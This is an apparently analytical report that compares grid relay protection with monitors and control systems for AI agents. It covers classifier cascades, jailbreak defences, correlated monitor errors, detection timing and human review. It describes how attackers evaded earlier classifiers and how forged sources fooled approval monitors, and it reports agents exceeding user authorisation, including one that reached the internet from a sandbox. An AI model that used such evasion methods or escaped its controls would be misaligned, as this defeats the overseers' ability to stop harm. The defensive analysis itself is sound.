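These figures are better for comparing schemes than for predicting how a particular line will perform. Everyone who wrote the study worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes relays. They measured the relays' own failure rate in the field, took other inputs from the literature, and estimated several others from experience, including wiring errors and common-mode failures.

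Two identical relays came out slightly more dependable than relays from two manufacturers, but this result depends on an assumption that engineers make more settings errors with the mixed pair. The Texas grid operator's guidelines generally advise against two identical systems, since one design flaw could disable both. In the analysis, thorough testing and review of settings mattered more than the choice of manufacturer. With common-mode failures included, it cut the dual-redundant scheme's unavailability from 1,178 to 268 millionths, although the size of that effect also depends on the paper's estimates.

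### Auto mode's filter and reasoning check

Auto mode combines its checks in sequence and exempts some actions from checking, such as edits inside the project folder. It always misses a harmful action that is exempt, however good the classifier is.

Every other action goes first to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model checks the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it. Most actions never reach the second stage, where the reasoning takes more computation. The second stage can also reuse most of the computation from the first, since only the last instruction differs.

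Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. The first had 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The second had 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterwards. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 synthetic cases |
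|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of the actions that the filter flagged, the reasoning check clears about 95% of the harmless ones, about 11% of the real harmful ones and 4% of the synthetic harmful ones. The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to nine cases out of 52, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

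Whether the reasoning check is worth its extra misses depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The filter alone would block another 8.1% of harmless actions and catch another 10.4% of harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would produce about 810 more false blocks and 0.1 fewer misses per 10,000 actions. The filter alone is better only if one miss does more harm than roughly 7,800 false blocks. For the synthetic cases at the same base rate, that threshold is about 20,800. For the real cases at a base rate of 1 in 100, it would be 77.

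The reasoning check is therefore easy to justify for most actions, but it may not be for a few irreversible ones. A false block usually makes the agent retry once, and losing a production database could well be 7,800 times as bad. An operator could let the filter alone decide on a short list of irreversible operations and keep both stages for everything else. Using the filter alone for everything would block about one harmless action in twelve, and many users would probably turn it off.

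### A cascade that averages its verdicts

Anthropic also uses a cascade against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how the company rebuilt its classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared four systems by paying people to try to break them.

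The oldest system used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output, and either could block. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer, so that neither the input nor the output looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. Attackers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, but the new classifier used 50% more computation.

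To reduce the computation needed, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the protected model computes internally while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls the external classifier and decides on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging keeps the information in the first score, so a very confident probe score can outweigh an uncertain classifier score, whereas in auto mode the second verdict replaces the first.

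| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

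Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate by running the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system would have refused 0.05%, so about 99% of what the probe flagged would have gone through. The false-block rate is therefore at most about 1 in 2,000 exchanges, and presumably lower because some of the refusals were justified.

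The saving in compute is clear, but the ranking by vulnerabilities is much less certain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the last system in about 198,000 queries, and with only one found, the true rate could be higher than any in the table. The number found also depends on the attackers' skill and effort, so it can't be used as a miss rate. The last system had a slightly higher rate of false blocks than the two before it.

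### How often language models err together

Relay engineers can often treat hardware failures as independent, because a worn capacitor in one relay doesn't cause a capacitor in another to wear out. Language models, however, learn from overlapping data by similar methods, and several research groups have measured how much their errors overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

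However, the 60% figure can't be used in the formulas for monitors, because a monitor that answers only yes or no has one way to be wrong about a given action, so two monitors that both err always agree. The formulas depend on how often both err on the same action, which is usually measured by the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors always err together.

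Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine models from seven families. The models had to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k voters with mean correlation ρ it is

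k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 independent votes.

On the first dataset, the nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. All nine models were wrong on 51 of its 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

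This may be partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, and a model that departs from the majority on those items isn't clearly mistaken. The models tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current.

Newer models don't appear to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among ten weaker judges (five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt), the correlation was only 0.21. More accurate judges thus seem to be less independent, although the experiment doesn't establish why.

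### The vote with shared errors

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two safeguards both let the same input through. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both monitors have the same miss rate m, this becomes m² + ρm(1 − m). The first term is the rate at which independent monitors would both miss, and the second is what shared errors add.

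A vote among three monitors requires one more assumption, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all three err together. A simple one is that the three monitors always give the same verdict on a share ρ of actions and err independently on the rest. The miss rate of a two-out-of-three vote is then ρm + (1 − ρ)(3m² − 2m³), and the false-block rate follows in the same way. The table recalculates the earlier example with the correlations that Hossain and colleagues and Kohli measured.

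| Correlation | Either of two: misses | Either of two: false blocks | Two out of three: misses | Two out of three: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.9% | 0.80% | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.21 (ten weaker judges) | 5.9% | 0.71% | 9.6% | 0.09% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine models) | 8.4% | 0.64% | 11.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.56 (three frontier models) | 10.8% | 0.58% | 12.9% | 0.23% |

Shared errors mostly reduce the benefit each combination is meant to provide. Letting either of two monitors block an action is meant to reduce misses, but at a correlation of 0.56 it leaves almost four times as many as it would if the monitors were independent. Its false blocks become slightly rarer, because the two monitors now raise many of their false alarms on the same actions. Voting loses most of its advantage on false blocks, which become nearly 50 times as frequent as with independent monitors, though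 it still has fewer misses and fewer false blocks than a single monitor. The correlation doesn't change the choice between the two rules in this model, and letting either monitor block is still better only if one miss does more harm than about 1,650 false blocks.

These rates are illustrative because the correlations come from tasks other than monitoring and combine all kinds of errors. A set of monitors could have strongly correlated misses and nearly independent false alarms, or the reverse.

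The same correlation between two monitors' misses increases their joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are accurate. With a correlation of 0.2, two monitors that each miss 17% of harmful actions miss them together about twice as often as independent ones would. If each misses only 0.25%, they do so about 80 times as often. The common-mode failures that Schweitzer and colleagues assumed for relays imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 and unavailabilities of about 0.25%, which explains why a seemingly small allowance for such failures had a large effect.

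The vote's miss rate also depends on how the errors cluster. With three monitors that each miss 17% and a correlation of 0.56 between every pair, the vote could miss anywhere from 10.8% to 23.2%. The rate is lowest if all three tend to miss the same actions. It rises above the 17% of a single monitor and reaches its maximum if errors come mainly in pairs, because two wrong monitors then outvote the one that is right.

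Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote can be more or less accurate than its members are on average. On the first dataset, the majority of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their average of 92%. On another, made for safety training, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the average of 71%. The majority of the ten weaker judges was wrong in 319 cases they examined, and removing one cluster of judges that tended to err together corrected 104 of those decisions.

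In an experiment with artificially altered labels, the measured correlation fell as the majority's decisions became less reliable. A single correlation figure can therefore make a combination of monitors look safer than it is, so an operator should test the whole combination on cases with known answers.

### Monitors with different evidence

Giving monitors different information might make their errors independent, even if using models from different companies doesn't. Results from Constitutional Classifiers++ support this idea. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity, along with external classifiers that read text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one small classifier also stopped more attacks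 than combining the two external classifiers, and it used less compute.

Auto mode applies the same idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. One monitor scans files and web pages before the agent sees them and adds a warning if they look suspicious. An attacker has to get past this monitor and then get the agent to do something that the classifier accepts. The classifier never receives the planted text.

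Safeguards that work differently can still make the same errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around an older open-weight model, including text filters, two probes and a separate guard model. When they let an attacker adapt to each safeguard, the guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, one other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five had no clear effect. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards let through arose because the model was easier to induce to answer some requests than others. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from separate measurements of each part. Correlated errors can't explain that gap, because overlapping false alarms would have lowered the total. A likelier reason is that some safeguards change the prompt or how the model responds, which alters what later safeguards judge.

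*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) most directly tests giving monitors separate evidence. An agent proposed to pay an invoice, and twelve monitors checked the details. Each monitor paired one of four small language models with one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. When an attacker forged one of these sources, the monitors that read it tended to approve the fraud whichever model they used, and the others almost never did. Whether two monitors read the same source predicted whether they would fail together under attack, and knowing whether they ran the same model did not improve the prediction.

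This suggests a different way of voting. Under Zanolini's rule, a payment goes through only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them, however many monitors object. The rule tolerates many mistaken objections because an attacker could persuade a monitor to object far more easily than to approve a fraud. On new data, with attacks designed to get correct payments blocked as well as frauds approved, it blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% while approving equally few frauds, and a simple majority blocked 57%.

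The rule failed under one attack, in which the only monitors still approving correct payments had all read the same source. No rule could have distinguished that situation from a forgery of that source. Adding a fixed program that compares the payment with the company's record solved the problem for all the attacks in the study, because text can't persuade such a program. Stronger language models only partly remove the need for this check. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all the persuasion, but both approved a fraud whenever the source they read had been forged. A vote among three of the best available models would therefore still approve a forged invoice if all three relied on it.

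Payments suit this approach because several records show the correct account and amount. Auto mode's hardest cases depend on whether the user has agreed to an operation, and the only evidence of that is what the user wrote. A second model reading the same messages would rely on the same evidence, like a second relay on the same instrument transformer. The only independent source is the user, and asking takes time and attention.

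## How much time a monitor has to act

A monitor has to act while the harm can still be undone. Asking the user, consulting a second record or watching the agent for a few more steps can make it more accurate, but each uses some of the available time. The monitor's own computation is often only a small part of the total time it needs.

### The time budget as a sum

A stop prevents the harm only if

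context + computation + queueing + stop order + taking effect + margin ≤ time budget.

Context is the time needed to collect the information for a verdict, and computation is the time needed to reach it. Queueing is the time spent waiting for the monitor to be free. The stop order then has to reach whatever can halt the action, and the halt takes time to work. The margin covers variation in all of these times.

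On a transmission line where the grid's stability requires fast clearing, the sum may have to fit into six cycles, or 0.1 seconds at 60 Hz. Generators near a fault speed up, as those near Miami did in 2008, and get ahead of the rest of the grid. In a simplified model where a generator delivers nothing during the fault, its lead after t seconds, in radians, is

2π × 60 × P × t² / (4H).

P is the power driving the generator, as a share of its rating. H is its inertia constant, which is how many seconds the energy in its spinning rotor could supply its rated power. At full load with an H of 4 seconds, the lead is about 14° after 6 cycles, 54° after 12 and 121° after 18. Doubling the clearing time quadruples the lead. Beyond a certain angle, the generator can't return to synchronism.

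How quickly an AI agent causes harm depends on what it is doing. Deleting a database may take a fraction of a second, while a leak grows with every file the agent sends.

The table compares a relay's time budget with that of a blocking monitor that checks an agent's tool call. The monitor's computing time comes from *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which measured 588 milliseconds per step for a language model judging an agent's actions. The other figures are plausible values chosen for illustration.

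| Part of the sum | Relay (6 cycles) | Agent's tool call (2-second limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 17 ms, for a signal from the far end of the line | 100 ms, for the user's messages and the repository's state |
| Computation | 17 ms | 590 ms |
| Queueing | None | 590 ms |
| Stop order | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Taking effect | 50 ms, for the breaker to interrupt the current | None, because the command hasn't started |
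| Margin | 12 ms | 710 ms |
| Total | 100 ms | 2,000 ms |

Half of the relay's time budget goes to waiting for the breaker, so a faster relay would help only a little. The blocking monitor has no such wait, and its two-second limit doesn't depend on how fast the harm would happen, because the action can't begin until the monitor returns a decision. The operator sets the limit based on how much delay users will accept, and decides whether the system should fail open or fail closed when time runs out.

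Queueing is the delay most likely to push a monitor past its time limit. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one server, the average wait is the computing time multiplied by ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the monitor is busy. If a monitor needs 0.59 seconds per check, each action waits another 0.59 seconds on average when the monitor is busy half the time, 5.3 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time, and 11 seconds at 95%. An operator that buys only enough computing power for average traffic will therefore exceed its time limit whenever many agents act at once.

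Waiting for a monitor also slows every harmless action. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) reports a median of 1.53 seconds between a coding agent's actions. A 0.59-second check before each action would make such an agent's work take about 38% longer.

An operator can avoid this delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor computes, but then the monitor has to act within the time budget. At the pace Modgil measured, the agent can take six more actions if the monitor needs ten seconds to detect and stop something. His agent used a small, fast model, so an agent built on a larger one would probably take fewer.

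### Why relays sometimes wait

Protection engineers build a delay into some relay elements. The most sensitive ones can pick up faults on neighbouring lines, and a delay of 5 to 7 cycles gives the breakers on those lines time to clear the fault. The reading then drops back, and the relay doesn't trip. If the sensitive elements on line 313 in Massachusetts had waited that long, the breakers on E157 might have acted first.

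The delay slows clearing when the fault is on the relay's own line. Seven cycles of delay plus three for the breaker already exceed a six-cycle budget. Engineers can accept this because a fault that only the most sensitive element detects usually draws little current and disturbs the grid less. Less sensitive elements still respond to severe faults at once.

The same division makes sense for an AI monitor, which can act immediately on strong evidence and keep watching when the evidence is weak. It needs a rule for how long to watch.

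### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies without testing more items than necessary. The tester chooses acceptable error rates, which determine when to stop collecting evidence.

For a monitor, let f be the tolerated false-block rate and m the tolerated miss rate. After each step the monitor updates the likelihood ratio for all the evidence so far and compares it with two boundaries:

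- block the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − m) / f;
- clear the agent if the ratio falls to m / (1 − f);
- otherwise, wait for the next step.

With a tolerated false-block rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the boundaries in Wald's test are 90 and about 0.1. The monitor in the earlier worked example had the same error rates, so a block by that monitor also had a likelihood ratio of 90. Wald's test reaches that strength of evidence by combining many weak signs.

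Suppose a crude check flags 30% of the steps in harmful runs and 5% of the steps in harmless ones. Each flag multiplies the ratio by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and each step without a flag multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74. A run might go like this:

| Step | Flagged? | Likelihood ratio so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.74 | Wait |
| 2 | Yes | 4.4 | Wait |
| 3 | No | 3.3 | Wait |
| 4 | Yes | 19.5 | Wait |
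| 5 | Yes | 117 | Block |

Three flags in a row would have led to a block at step 3, and eight steps without a flag would have cleared the agent. On average, the test takes about 14 steps to decide on a harmful run and 12 on a harmless one. A fixed-length test would need 25 steps to keep both error rates within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the run is harmful or harmless.

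The boundaries are slightly approximate, so the true false-block rate can be as high as f / (1 − m), or 1.1% in this example. The boundaries also leave out the base rate, so an operator still has to use the expected-cost rule to check whether a ratio of 90 justifies a block.

Two of the test's assumptions fit AI agents badly. It assumes that each step provides independent evidence, but an agent stuck on a broken tool may trigger the same flag ten times for one reason, and the test would count that as ten pieces of evidence. It also assumes that a run is harmful or harmless from the beginning, so if an agent behaved well for eight steps and then started deleting files, the test would already have cleared it. A safety monitor should therefore drop the lower boundary or restart the test each time it reaches that boundary.

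### Learn then Bet

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted sequential testing to AI agents and kept only the upper boundary. Their method learns a set of simple rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed", and checks them at each step. The rules may fire often in healthy runs too, so a single firing proves little.

The monitor then treats the evidence as a gambler's money. It starts with 1 unit and bets at each step that the rules will fire more often than a reference rate p, which lies between their typical rates in successful and failed runs. Its money is multiplied by

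e^(λX) / (1 − p + p × e^λ),

where X is 1 if the rules fire and 0 if they don't, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the rules fire no more often than p, the bets are fair or losing ones, and the chance that the money ever grows to 1/α is at most α. The monitor intervenes when it reaches that amount.

In their experiment p was 0.78, λ was about 0.33 and α was 0.01, so the money had to grow a hundredfold before the monitor could intervene. Each step where the rules fired multiplied the money by 1.065, and each step where they didn't multiplied it by 0.77, which cancelled about four firings. Even if the rules fired at every step, the monitor couldn't intervene before step 73. Wald's test would use the same multipliers to distinguish a firing rate of 78% from one of 83%, and rates that close take many steps to tell apart.

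The method's guarantee covers the next run, given the rules it learned. For a chosen confidence of, say, 90%, the training data will with at least that probability produce rules for which

chance of stopping a run that needed no intervention ≤ δ + e.

The first term, δ, accounts for learning the rules from a limited sample. The second, e, is at most α if the reference rate is high enough, and grows quickly if it is too low. If δ is 2% and the reference rate is high enough, an α of 1% limits false interventions to 3%, and an α of 5% limits them to 7%. A similar bound covers the chance that, by a given step, the monitor has not stopped a run that needs stopping.

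The guarantee requires past and future runs of the same kind to be interchangeable, so a new model or a new sort of task can invalidate it. It also requires that leaving one run out of the training data makes little difference to the results for most runs, and that the order of the training runs makes no difference. Chen and colleagues used the proof language Lean to check the proofs by computer, but no proof can establish that a given operator's agents meet these conditions.

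The method was tested on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, using 180 tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. In this test, "needing intervention" meant failing the task, not doing harm.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | 98 | 22 |
| Stopped by the monitor | 29 (29.6%) | 3 (13.6%) |

The monitor saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but it was a weak detector. A stop only about doubled the odds that the run would have failed. The false-stop rate is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 5% to 33%. The guarantee is also weak here because the training data apparently included only 34 successful runs. With so few, δ would be about 25% at 90% confidence even if the rules were perfectly stable.

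The method suits failures that waste money gradually. A monitor that can't act before step 73 would be far too slow to stop an agent about to delete a database. In that case, a monitor has to intervene after a single strong sign.

### Counting seconds or counting steps

Many monitors keep a running score that rises with each bad sign and falls when nothing bad happens. The score can fall with each second or with each step. The choice makes no difference for a relay that samples the current at a fixed rate, but it matters for an agent, which may act every second or two in a fast loop and then wait minutes for a test suite or a person's approval.

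Modgil showed how much this matters by replaying 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. His monitor kept a score, modelled on human frustration, that rose when the agent ran into trouble and faded towards a resting level with a half-life of 150 seconds. The alarm was on whenever the score was at least 0.7. He added a pause before every action, keeping its length the same within each replay and changing it between replays.

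| Pause before each action | Runs in which the score reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run | Median alarms if only upward crossings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent took the same actions in every row, but the alarm came on and stayed on when the pauses were short and rarely sounded when they were long.

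The reason is easier to see with a simpler score that Modgil also tested, which has the same half-life and rises by 0.15 with each error, up to a maximum of 1. If 30% of actions are errors, the score gains 0.045 per action on average. When actions are 1.53 seconds apart, it loses only 0.7% of its value between actions, so it climbs to the maximum. When they are 60 seconds apart, it loses 24% and levels off at about 0.19, far below the alarm level.

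Counting steps removes this dependence on speed. Modgil's step-based monitor used CUSUM, a standard method from industrial quality control. The monitor's score rises by 1 with each error, falls by 0.1 with every step and never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1. This method resembles a Wald test that restarts whenever the evidence favours a harmless run. The monitor's alarms came at the same steps in all 20 runs, whatever the pause.

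The alarm was still noisy, firing 26 times. An operator can fix this by sounding it only when the score rises past the threshold, and not again until the score has dropped well below it. In Modgil's replays this reduced the time-based alarm to between zero and three firings per run, but it couldn't make an alarm sound when long pauses had lowered the score. An operator therefore needs both changes. Even then, the alarms didn't match the moments when human annotators thought someone should step in, and the annotators barely agreed with each other.

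Modgil clarified in a correction to the paper that the constant alarm is not general to coding agents. He had measured the pace over 65 intervals in five runs with a small model. A companion study found that agents built on frontier models acted more slowly, and that the score never reached the maximum in its shorter sessions. Operators have to record their own agents' pace to know how a time-based monitor will behave.

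A monitor should count steps when it weighs evidence, but it should measure the time it has left to act in seconds, because a single step, such as a command that uploads a customer database, can take a second or an hour.

### What each speed can still prevent

Delays in existing systems range from under a microsecond to half an hour or more. The table uses Modgil's median pace to convert each delay into a number of agent actions, which may be too high for slower agents.

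| Kind of check | Delay | Further actions by the agent | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Under 0.001 ms | None | Any action the rules recognise |
| A model's verdict before the action | About 0.6 seconds | None, because the agent waits | Harm that depends on context, even if irreversible |
| A central halt | Up to 35 seconds after the order | Up to 23 | The later stages of a longer attack or leak |
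| An alert within 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | About 1,200 | Harm that builds up over hours |
| A review within 30 minutes of the session's end | The whole session, plus up to 30 minutes | All of them | Misuse of stolen data or passwords, and repeats in later sessions |

Dhodapkar and Pishori built the fastest of these monitors. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. A table built from past runs lists how often agents in each situation, on each type of task, went on to commit a violation within a set number of steps. The monitor then only has to look up an entry in the table to check an action.

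On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. The language model judging each step detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs. Showing that model the three latest actions increased detection to 57.9%, but it also increased false alarms to 47.1% and the delay to 646 milliseconds.

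The speed figure needs qualifying because fixed rules could classify only 85% of the steps, and a language model classified the rest. If each of the language model's classifications takes as long as the judge did, the average delay is nearly 90 milliseconds per step. Dhodapkar and Pishori quote 5 to 28 milliseconds for Pro2Guard, another monitor that predicts violations from past runs.

The accuracy may also reflect the type of task more than the agent's behavior. In the full set of 357 runs, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of debugging and system administration tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 96.8% of the violations, with false alarms in 11.7% of the safe runs. The definition of a violation was also crude, since sending an email after reading sensitive data could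 count as one even if the agent had removed that data from the message.

A warning 3.7 steps ahead gives the monitor about 6 seconds at Modgil's pace. That is enough time for a model to examine the case more carefully, but not for a halt that takes 35 seconds.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a system for stopping models across the company's research computers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor that finds a problem can raise an alert or send the job's identifier to Control Room to have the job stopped. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay arises because a cache stores recent permissions, so a job can continue for a while after OpenAI has withdrawn its permission. OpenAI is working towards an instant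 stop.

This halt works by refusing further output, so a command the agent has already started can presumably still finish. Stopping that command would require a separate control on the machine running it.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it is working again. An outage could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which would be a very large false block, but an agent that disabled the system would be halted too.

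A fast halt is useful only if the order to halt comes quickly. In September 2026, two months before OpenAI described Control Room, one of its agents reached the internet from a training sandbox meant to isolate it. The agent ran for two and a half hours, Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards since then include training without any internet connection and an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

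OpenAI's slower checks examine more evidence. In March 2026 the company described a monitor for its internal coding agents that reads their tool use and reasoning after a session ends. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor reviews sessions within 30 minutes of completion and passes suspicious ones to people. After a ten-minute session, this may be soon enough to cancel a leaked password before anyone uses it. But if a session lasts for days, harm from the first hour can go unnoticed until the session ends.

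*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI added for long-running agents. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions during the session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never have approved. It can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

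OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its more capable models during training and testing. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and refer anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. Together, these checks use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first suspicion. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

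If those targets still apply, a case that needs a human decision could take an hour and 35 seconds from first suspicion to halt, long enough for almost 2,400 actions at Modgil's pace. Control Room's delay accounts for about 1% of that time, so removing it would hardly change the total. Removing it would matter a great deal, though, when a monitor triggers the halt without waiting for a human decision.

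## Decisions too fast or too many for human review

People are slow compared with agents, and there are usually far fewer of them than there are decisions to check.

### Two tests for human review

A person's review can prevent harm only if

noticing + reading + deciding < time left before the effect is irreversible

and

cases per day × time per case ≤ reviewers' working time per day.

The time left is the time budget minus the time the monitor takes to raise an alarm and the time a stop needs to take effect.

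A permission prompt gives the reviewer time to decide, because the action waits for an answer. Prompts usually fail because there are too many to review. An alert about something already under way is more likely to fail because the reviewer sees it too late, since they may be asleep or in a meeting when it arrives.

Volume quickly becomes a problem for the hypothetical company whose agents carry out 10,000 actions a day. The table assumes five minutes of review per case and uses the false-block rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's two stages.

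| What people review | Cases per day | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 833 |
| Actions flagged by the fast filter (8.5%) | 850 | 71 |
| Actions flagged by both stages (0.4%) | 40 | 3.3 |

One person could review the cases in the last row in less than half a working day, while the middle row would take nine people working full time. Even in the last row, the work would be dull, because only about one case in 50 would be harmful at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

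A reviewer who has almost as many cases as they can handle also starts to decide them too late. In the simple queueing model used above for monitors, if one person has 3.3 hours of cases in an eight-hour day, each case waits 3.6 minutes on average. If the number of cases doubles, the average wait rises to 25 minutes. If it triples, the work takes more than eight hours a day and the backlog keeps growing.

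### What grid staff decide

Relays on the power grid trip without human approval because protection may have to clear a fault in 0.1 seconds, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a light. Engineers choose the relay's settings in advance. After a trip, dispatchers restore service, and engineers work out whether the relay should have tripped and change its settings if necessary, as they did in Massachusetts.

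The Florida blackout shows that decisions to remove protection need a second person. The substation equipment ran without local protection for about 37 minutes, long enough for somebody to question the engineer's decision. In AI oversight, the similar decisions are to loosen a monitor's settings, add a standing permission or start a session with the checks off. These come up much less often than tool calls and don't have to be made immediately.

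### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between human reviewers and auto mode's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

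The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one side caught, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have blocked a command, the miss rate would have been 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. The testers added so little because they caught very few commands, not because they made the same errors as the classifier. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, close to the actual 110.

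The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could account for part of the drop.

The study has important limits. The testers had no stake in an artificial codebase, which may have made them careless. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or convinced them that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it didn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier evidently doesn't do that, given its 0.4% false-block rate on real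 traffic, but the testers' false-block rate is unknown.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real cases depend on what the user meant to allow. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's March test, and people might do relatively better on those, since they know what they asked for. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

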